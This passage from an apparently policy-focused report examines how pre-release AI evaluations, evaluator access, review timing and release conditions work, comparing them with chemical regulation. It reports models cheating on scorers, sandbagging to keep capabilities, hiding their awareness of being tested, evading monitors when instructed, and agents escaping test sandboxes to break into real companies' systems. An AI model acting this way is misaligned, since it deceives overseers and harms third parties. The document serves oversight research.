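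The shortage of long tasks makes these problems worse. A suite whose longest tasks take about a day can't distinguish well between a model that can do a week's work and one that can do a month's. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a weaker model than Sol, estimates its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that interval is less than five times the bottom. For Sol, the top is eight times the bottom with the standard method, and almost 900 times if METR discards the attempts in which Sol cheated.

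A law requiring extra safeguards for models that score above 24 hours would not have applied to Sol under METR's standard scoring method, but would have under the other two. Lawmakers could specify the scoring method in advance, which would settle whether the law applies but not how capable the model is.

METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a sensible judgement, but it relied partly on the developer's own numbers. It also assumed that Sol was close to the trend, and a large departure from the trend is one of the things a regulator would most want to know about.

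### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make even a well-designed test misleading. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's model family the newest scored highest.

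This shows that models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that they think about the difference during a test or act on it. The measurement also depends on how it is set up. Using a fixed set of questions lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08, and the results varied with which company's model had produced the records of real use.

Evaluators can also look for awareness in a model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the first setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour didn't provide substantial evidence about whether the model was well behaved, partly because of this awareness and partly because the tests were short.

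These rates are hard to compare across reports. Apollo found a rate of 16% in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. The 43% is well above the 27.7% in the Astra report, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the version, settings and scenarios.

A low rate of stated awareness may also mean only that the model doesn't mention what it has noticed. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant rates of evaluation awareness that it doesn't always state. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 5, the rate of stated awareness was significantly higher than in earlier models. The rate fell for Claude Opus 4.6, but further analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. The blogger thezvi quotes this finding in *Claude Opus 4.6* and predicts that later models will get better at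 recognising tests and mention it less.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 deliberately underperformed in some tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo had often given the model strong goals in these tests, and those goals significantly influenced how deceptive it was, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 does this in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that when researchers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform undetected. OpenAI hasn't reported that Astra does this without being instructed to.

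A model might behave better in a test than in real use because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nothing in the simulation is real. AISI couldn't rule out the second explanation for the simulated attacks described earlier. In the screening calculation, a model that hides an ability lowers the test's catch rate, and an official couldn't tell this from the results.

OpenAI tried to check whether awareness explained Astra's better behaviour in the replay of internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed signs of awareness in 9.6% of the runs, and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the difference, though awareness that didn't show in the models' reasoning still could.

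More realistic tests may reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and watched for sabotage. They also examined how well the models could tell tests from real use, which helps readers judge how far awareness of being tested might have affected the results. Evaluators can build realistic scenarios for coding work because they have plenty of real examples to copy. Such scenarios are harder to build for situations that have never happened, such as a model getting the chance to copy itself to another company's servers.

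### What more access would show

How much access a developer gives outside evaluators determines which explanations for a pass the evaluators can rule out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs. With grey-box access, they can also see some internals or train the model on their own data. With white-box access, they have full access to its internal workings. The table splits black-box access in two because the difference between the two kinds matters so much in practice.

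| Access | What the evaluator can do | What a pass still leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box, ordinary interface | Send requests and read the answers | The model may have the ability but refuse to use it, or a filter may have blocked the answer |
| Black-box, helpful-only version with filters off | Test the ability without refusals | Better methods might bring out more, or the model might be holding back |
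| Grey-box | Train the model on relevant examples and see how likely it considers each possible answer | The training may have been too brief or used the wrong examples |
| White-box | Inspect and alter the model's internal activity | Evaluators may misread what they find |

A helpful-only version is a model without the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Using one makes the biggest difference in tests of weapons and hacking skills. If the ordinary product refuses 60 requests, the evaluator learns about its safeguards but almost nothing about what the model could do if someone got around them.

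Grey-box access can reduce the number of trials needed under the 3/n rule. An evaluator who can see that a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a dangerous short answer doesn't have to ask thousands of times to find it. This works less well for a hacking task with hundreds of steps. Training the model on similar tasks can also reveal an ability that ordinary instructions don't bring out, and a criminal could do the same training with published weights.

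White-box access can reveal things that a model doesn't write in its output. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that researchers examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that in about 29% of transcripts from their main set of behaviour tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. An evaluator with ordinary access would have seen only what the model wrote.

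Deeper access carries risks because someone could misuse a helpful-only model, and detailed outputs can reveal how a company built its system. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators run approved tools there, or by having them work on site. Developers would still have to spend staff time setting this up.

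OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without its usual safeguards and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. This is more than many evaluators get, but it is still black-box access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. They suggest that minimal access may be enough for a small update to an existing model, and that white-box access may be suitable when the decision to deploy depends on the results. That decision would often depend on the results if evaluation were a condition of release.

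METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated openly and that OpenAI noticed and shared similar incidents, because this suggested that more dangerous tendencies would also be detected. If a later model showed far less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide it. METR says evaluators can't use a traditional pre-release test to distinguish a model that behaves well from one that hides its problems well, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

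### Four partial remedies

Developers can allow for these errors with a safety margin, as the EU's Code of Practice requires. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model reaches a high cyber risk tier when it can solve half of the hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A company might find that its model can solve half of the two-hour problems, estimate that better testing would have doubled that time, and expect improved tools to double it again before the next test. That brings the estimate to eight hours, so the company should treat the model as having reached the tier.

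Margins work well when evaluators know roughly how large their errors are. They would have been of little use for Sol, whose intervals run from 5 to 11,400 hours. They also don't protect against a model that fails on purpose, because its score could be wrong by any amount.

Developers could also disclose how much effort they put into testing. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores across a range of computing budgets, along with the number of attempts and the feedback the model received. A regulator could then see whether the score was still rising when the test ended, and a developer with an incentive to choose a weak test would find it harder to hide that choice.

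Current disclosures about testing are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for matching its elicitation to the efforts of likely attackers. The developer listed its methods, including fine-tuning and teams of agents, but didn't say what resources it expected attackers to have or how much compute it used for fine-tuning. Better disclosure would help officials discount a pass on a weak test, but they still wouldn't know what an untried method would have found.

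Independent replication can catch broken software, selective reporting and honest mistakes. In the invented example, 12 of the 20 dangerous models got past the test that catches 40%. If a second laboratory ran an equally weak test that missed models for unrelated reasons, about 7 would get past both (20 × 0.6 × 0.6). If both laboratories used the same restricted interface and instructions, they might miss the same 12.

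Replication also requires continued access to the same version of the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping that access even after a newer version has replaced it. The second laboratory must also be free to report what it finds. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

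Finally, a developer can assume that the model is dangerous and test its safeguards. The result then depends much less on whether evaluators have found everything the model can do. One of OpenAI's tests of Astra measured resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. If attacks succeeded independently, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of success at the old rate and about 330 at the new one.

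Real attackers learn from their failures, so 330 is probably too optimistic. OpenAI also ran tests in which an automated attacker adjusted its approach after each answer, and counted the defence as successful only if the model resisted every attempt. These tests are a better guide, but they have the same weakness as capability tests. A failure to break the safeguards may mean only that the testers didn't think of the right attack.

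Testing safeguards helps most when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, where it can watch for new attacks and repair the filters. If the developer publishes the weights, users can remove many of the safeguards, so the developer has to show instead that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

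## Evaluation time and the pace of new models

Larger computing budgets, deeper access and a second laboratory can make a passed test more convincing, but they take time. Chemical regulators can usually wait. In a standard cancer study, a laboratory doses rats for about two years, most of their lifespan, and then spends months examining the tissues. But a solvent may be on sale for decades, and its molecule does not change during the study.

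AI models change much faster. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of general capability and tracks which model leads it. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. At that rate, about 15 models would take the lead during a two-year rat study.

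The seven-week figure somewhat exaggerates the turnover. Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and some changes were between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini. A model also stays on sale after it loses the lead, and it remains just as dangerous.

Time on the market is therefore a fairer basis for comparison. Suppose a company sells a chemical for 30 years and a model for one year. A 30-day test takes up about 8% of the model's year, and the same share of the chemical's 30 years would be about two and a half years. A month of testing is not obviously excessive by the standards of chemical law. But REACH often lets a company sell a substance while a long study is under way, so the wait costs the company much less.

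### What a month of review costs

One measure of a delay in release is how far the best models advance during it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses time horizons like METR's, but at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. AISI estimates from METR's data on software tasks that the horizon of leading models has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if the data include Claude Mythos Preview.

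If the horizon doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows by about 19% during a 30-day review (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19) and eightfold in a year (2^3 = 8). The table shows the same calculation with AISI's two estimates for hacking tasks.

| Estimated doubling time | Growth in 30 days | Growth in 60 days | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
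| 4 months (software tasks) | 19% | 41% | 8-fold |
| 4.7 months (hacking tasks, estimate of February 2026) | 16% | 34% | 5.9-fold |
| 8 months (hacking tasks, estimate of November 2025) | 9% | 19% | 2.8-fold |

These doubling times are rough. AISI cut its estimate for hacking from 8 months to 4.7 over one winter, and two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends. Leaving any one model out of the February estimate gives a figure between 4.1 and 5 months. The suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. AISI also warns that its curve describes past results and is not a forecast.

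Progress looks less dramatic on Epoch AI's index. Epoch reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which comes to about 1.2 points in 30 days. That is half the difference between the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released seven weeks apart.

Developers can train their next model while evaluators test the current one, so a 30-day review wouldn't slow AI development by 19%. If every model waited 30 days, the public would get each one a month late, but the delays would add up only if a review stopped a company from starting its next model. A company whose rivals escape review has a stronger objection, since 30 days is about 60% of the median time at the top.

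A month's progress is also small compared with the error in the measurements. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 5 to 40 hours. That eightfold range equals a year of frontier progress at the fastest rate in the table. If an extra month of testing narrowed the range substantially, the added precision would improve the evidence more than the delay would date it.

### A trial overtaken by new models

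The strongest way to find out whether AI helps people do something dangerous is a randomised trial, in which some people get the AI and others don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience five tasks that model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety filters that normally block some biology questions.

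The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped. People with AI got further through almost every stage of the work, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. So few people in either group finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. By a rough calculation, raising that chance to 80% would take about 650 participants.

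The models also changed during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, with four days left. The results therefore come from a mixture of models, most of them older.

The paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the trial's last session. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro the next day. Opus 4.6 scored 155.6 on Epoch's index, while o3, one of the strongest models available when the trial began, scored 147.1. Hong and colleagues warn that better models, better tools and more practised users could change the result, and that their estimate may not suit a worst-case assessment.

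A regulator could see the results before publication, but the laboratory work alone took eight weeks, which is longer than the median leading model stays in first place. Requiring a new trial for every model would be impractical, but occasional trials could show how much weight to put on faster tests. The same generation of models did very well on written biology tests, so the trial suggests that those scores overstated how much a novice could do with the models' help. A regulator could use that finding to interpret the next model's scores, though it would need to repeat the trial periodically to see whether the gap between test scores and novices' performance had closed.

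### The version that evaluators tested

Outside evaluators who want more time before a launch have to start earlier, while the developer is still changing the model, so they may test a version that is never released.

AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The model couldn't finish Cooling Tower, a second simulation that involves industrial equipment.

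AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally capable versions could differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower and the results on other benchmarks make chance a less likely explanation for the difference.

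Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes an early internal version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April. Some published comparisons used the early version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and readers concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Together, the two accounts suggest that the partners received a more capable model than the one AISI had first tested.

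A release condition could deal with this by requiring the developer to record exactly which version the evaluators had, for example with a digital fingerprint of its weights. If the released version differs, the evaluators could repeat a small set of the most informative tests on it, which would take a few days instead of another month. A large improvement on the repeated tests would be a reason to redo the rest.

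### How long outside evaluators get

Developers and evaluators publish little about how long outside tests last. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a forthcoming model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One of the GPT-4 testers said some dangerous capabilities had been discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said automation had made its tests quicker. METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 that month in a relatively short time.

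For the models of 2026, the public knows more about the official time limits than about how long evaluators actually get. The US framework allows up to 30 days, and the EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Those 20 days include designing or adapting a test, fixing its software and analysing the results, so the model may be running for only part of that time. Under the European Commission's text, a company's Model Report must describe the access and other resources that outside evaluators received, so the AI Office could compare companies and publish typical figures.

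Adding computers shortens only some of this work. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy took a median of 42.6 hours. Evaluators can run 50 attempts at once, but they have to read the results before they can repair a broken tool or try a different approach. If a round takes two days to run and one day to read, a 30-day review allows ten rounds and a one-week review allows two. Each round takes longer as models become able to work for longer.

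Evaluators can build their tests before a model arrives, as AISI did with Zero Energy, but the tests go out of date. Suppose the best models can do three-hour tasks today and the longest tasks in a new suite take 12 hours. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, they would reach 12 hours in eight months. If the suite took five of those months to build, it would be useful for only three. The longest tasks in AISI's main set of short hacking exercises take about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of them on every attempt.

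### When a changed model needs new tests

Several of the laws and bills described earlier require a new report or review after a "substantial modification". The most explicit definition of this term is in the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill. It covers significant changes in how a company deploys a model that make a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model and releasing its weights.

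This definition is rather circular, because a company has to know something about the risk before it can tell whether the change requires an assessment. It also refers to how the company deploys the model, so a developer might argue that further training doesn't count if customers use the model as before. That would be strange, given what a later checkpoint did for Mythos Preview. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write more detailed criteria, which could resolve this. Until then, developers would mostly apply their own process.

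The bill deals better with a company that makes many small changes to a model below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, because later training by the same developer counts towards the total. If the original training took 8 × 10^25 operations and later rounds took another 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the bill covers the model.

The EU Code ties new assessments to the company's own argument for releasing the model. A company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include:

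- further training, new tools or a larger computing budget that materially changes what the model can do
- a material change in how people use it
- a serious incident or near miss, including one that involves a similar model
- better evaluation methods, or other evidence that the original assessment was materially wrong

If the company changes the model deliberately, it has to finish a full assessment and update the report before customers get the new version, but it doesn't have to redo parts of the earlier assessment that still apply. If something else triggers the update, the company has "a reasonable amount of time", and then normally five business days to send the AI Office the confirmed update.

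The last example matters most for a general-purpose model, because people keep learning more about the same weights. AISI's success with Astra on Zero Energy in December could be a trigger of this kind, since it showed what the model could do with enough time. But OpenAI may already have allowed for such a result in its safety margin, and the company is the first to judge whether its justification still holds.

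### Reports at fixed intervals

A regulator can also review a company on a schedule, however many models it releases. OpenAI released six main models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or one every 52 days on average. If each had required a 30-day review, evaluators would have been reviewing an OpenAI model more than half the time. A report every six months would cover three or four of these models at once, and reviewers could spend more time on the safeguards and working practices the models share.

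Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act rely mainly on periodic reviews, with the drawback that a company can release a model the day after a report. The EU Code requires a signatory to assess each new model before release, and supplements this with an updated report to the AI Office on the signatory's most capable models at least every six months. The signatory can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, or if a more capable one is less than a month away.

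The exception for unchanged models has a weakness, because people can discover better ways to use a model after its release, and attackers may have learned how to get around its filters. The rule on undermined justifications still applies, but it depends on the company noticing these developments. A short report every six months on what outsiders had learned about an unchanged model would take little work and could reveal what the company missed.

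### Borrowing results from an older model

Reusing evidence saves even more time. The EU Code has a counterpart to REACH's read-across between similar chemicals, its category of "similarly safe or safer" models. The company compares its new model with a reference model, one risk at a time. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
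- The model scores no higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date tests of general ability and of the ability relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, for example in behaviour or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

The reference model must normally have been through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. Models that were on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve as reference models, even without such an assessment. If the new model qualifies for every risk, the company can skip both the six-monthly updates and the outside evaluation.

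The category works well for smaller, cheaper versions of an existing model. GPT-5.4 Mini scores 149.0 on Epoch's index and the full GPT-5.4 scores 156.2, so testing Mini as thoroughly as the full model would probably waste the evaluators' time. The category shouldn't help a new leading model, which by definition scores higher than its predecessors. The Code therefore directs most of the testing to the models people know least about.

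Read-across fails when two chemicals look alike but behave differently in the body. Hexane and heptane are solvents whose molecules differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms. The body turns hexane into a compound that damages nerves, but it makes much less of the equivalent compound from heptane. A toxicologist who knows how the damage happens can see why heptane's results don't apply to hexane. AI evaluators rarely understand a model well enough to make such an argument, so they rely more on whether two models have similar scores.

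Models with similar scores on single steps can differ widely on a task with many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 96.3% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing the whole attack is 0.963^32, or about 30%. If its chance at each step rises to 98.4%, its chance of completing the attack doubles to about 60%. A quick test of single steps would show a gain of only about two percentage points, which a company might dismiss as minor. This calculation assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent, which isn't true of a real attack, but its results match those of the Mythos checkpoints, which had 3 and 6 successes in 10 attempts.

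Quick tests can also be too easy to separate two strong models. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 and the stronger Mythos Preview both scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare them, which hid a large difference. After adding harder tests, Epoch put that version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking (range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The Code calls for state-of-the-art tests, but a company in a hurry may not have harder ones ready.

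Evidence about behaviour transfers from one model to another less reliably than evidence about ability. OpenAI and AISI disagreed about whether Astra or Sol was more likely to go beyond its instructions, so a good result for Sol would have been a poor guide to how Astra would behave in either organisation's tests. But if two models share a filter that runs separately from them on the company's servers, results for the filter may carry over well, unless the newer model is better at disguising what the filter looks for.

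A reference model can also lose its status, for example because evaluators discover a danger they had missed. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it skipped. Meanwhile, customers can keep using a model whose safety evidence the company no longer considers sound. Six months is a long time when the median leader lasts seven weeks. A shorter deadline would make sense at least when the reference model turned out to be dangerous, because the newer model may well have the same problem.

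### Release in stages

A company can also release a model to a few users first and to everyone later, which the EU Code lists as an example of a safety measure. It might start with vetted customers, widen access as it learns from their use, and hold back the weights at first. Some people then get the model before testing is finished, and evaluators have more time before it reaches the general public.

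Mythos Preview shows what this can achieve. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Anthropic released the model's successors on 9 June, nine weeks after that access began.

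Mythos Preview's abilities may not fully explain the partners' findings. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, reported that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But the partners' reports gave Anthropic and everyone else evidence about real software that AISI's simulations couldn't provide.

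A first stage without serious incidents is only limited evidence that a public launch would be safe. Suppose vetted customers use a model 10,000 times without a serious incident. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%. If the public uses the model 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 serious incidents a day. Vetted customers are also unlikely to try to build weapons or rob banks, so the rate among the public could be higher.

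For staged release to work as a release condition, the law would have to specify what evidence a company needs to move from one stage to the next. It could require the company's own tests before the first stage and an outside evaluator's results before the second. Otherwise, the company could widen access after a few weeks even if nobody had learned anything. The two-week restriction on GPT-5.6 may be an example, since nobody has said publicly what ended it. Publishing the weights would have to come last, because nobody can practically recall them.

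## Risks that a condition on market release does not reach

A release condition rests on the assumption that a model does little harm until outsiders can use it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. All of these break-ins happened during the kind of testing that a release condition would require.

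### Break-ins during testing

OpenAI had set many agents, which are running copies of a model that can act on a computer, to work on hacking exercises in isolated environments. Some of them escaped onto the internet. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, ran code on dozens of its servers, and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the company never intended to release this model, a release condition would not have applied to it.

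Many of the 898 tasks may have had no solution. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many agents had already worked out the answers but assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had found them, which OpenAI's version did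 not do.

The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's response or the earlier incidents during training. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The trouble started during training, before a condition on release would apply. According to OpenAI, an agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. One of the company's teams noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several such warning signs.

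Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but Anthropic and its contractor, the Israeli security company Irregular, had left a connection open by mistake. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model was responsible for the third incident. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

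Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, but after more analysis it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

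Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, still blames a configuration error, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. OpenAI, Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Lahav's explanation is compatible with Anthropic's, since an open connection gave the models an opportunity they didn't have to take. METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, but until it reports, the public has only Anthropic's account of them.

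In both companies' tests, the models ran without the full protections of the customer versions. When OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the exercise could fall more than 100-fold. Anthropic says its released safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in the three incidents it disclosed in July. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check this while it withheld the logs. The company had promised in July to publish a redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, but said it couldn't release the others at that time because it had to protect the organisations affected.

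If the companies are right, these models were more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been after release. Evaluators often have to remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, so a law requiring more of this testing would create more opportunities for accidents unless it also covered the security of the tests. Still, releasing the same models without safeguards would have been much worse, because some customers would have wanted to use them in attacks.

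### Why chemical law treats research lightly

REACH is generous to research. Most laboratory work falls below its one-tonne threshold for registration. For larger quantities used to develop a product or process, a company can notify ECHA and get a five-year exemption from registration. ECHA can require that only trained staff handle the substance under controlled conditions, that the public has no access to it, and that the company collects what is left at the end. The American chemicals law has a similar exemption for small research quantities.

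The reasoning is that a small, contained amount can hurt only a few people. If a chemist makes 50 grams of a toxic solvent, the people in the room may be at risk, but a factory that makes a tonne has 20,000 times as much. Requiring a 90-day animal study before the chemist could make the first 50 grams would also prevent a lot of useful research, including research into safer substances.

Neither small quantity nor containment limits the risk of research models as well as it does for research chemicals. A company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments. Experimental models may also be more capable than anything on sale, while most new chemicals are no more toxic than existing ones. Unlike a chemical, a model can also search for ways to escape containment.

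Research on genetically modified microbes is a closer comparison, because the microbes can multiply and spread. EU law on their contained use sorts this work into four risk classes. A laboratory has to assess the risk and match its containment to the class. For the two most dangerous classes, it needs the authorities' consent before starting, even if it never plans to sell anything. Biologists know much better how to classify microbes by risk than AI researchers know how to classify models, but the law is a precedent for regulating an experiment according to what could escape from it.

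### Models that stay inside the company

A model can also have large effects without escaping or going on sale. Developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments, including work on the next model. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR found benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable unreleased model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

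That last figure may be unreliable because it comes from informal polls and interviews. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The benchmark trend is better evidence, though it doesn't show how much of the progress depended on any one model.

A model used only inside a company could write unnoticed flaws into its successor's training code, and a thief could steal its weights. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

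Outsiders can't easily check either judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing the causes of the acceleration could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable argument against publication, but a much weaker one against showing the evidence confidentially to a government office.

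Existing rules and proposals do cover internal models to some extent.

| Rule or proposal | What the company must do about internal use | What outsiders receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Continue developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable | The AI Office gets the Model Report when the company places the model on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, if it is a large developer | A state office gets summaries of any such risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
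| Anthropic's framework | Assess internal models that are substantially riskier than those it offers to customers | The public gets a risk report at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act would also make large developers explain how they decide whether to use a model internally. None of these rules requires anyone outside the company to examine a model before its staff start using it.

The EU's position is the hardest to interpret. As explained earlier, a developer may place one of the most capable models on the market by putting it into service for its own European staff. It could probably avoid this by limiting the model to staff outside Europe. OpenAI's research model would be even harder to bring under the Act, which excludes testing before a model reaches the market. That exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as trials of a system for its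 intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

Under Anthropic's proposal, a company could start using a much riskier model the day after a risk report and disclose nothing about it for almost six months. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, it would grow about 2.8-fold in six months (2^1.5). Anthropic acknowledges that reports may need to become more frequent if progress accelerates.

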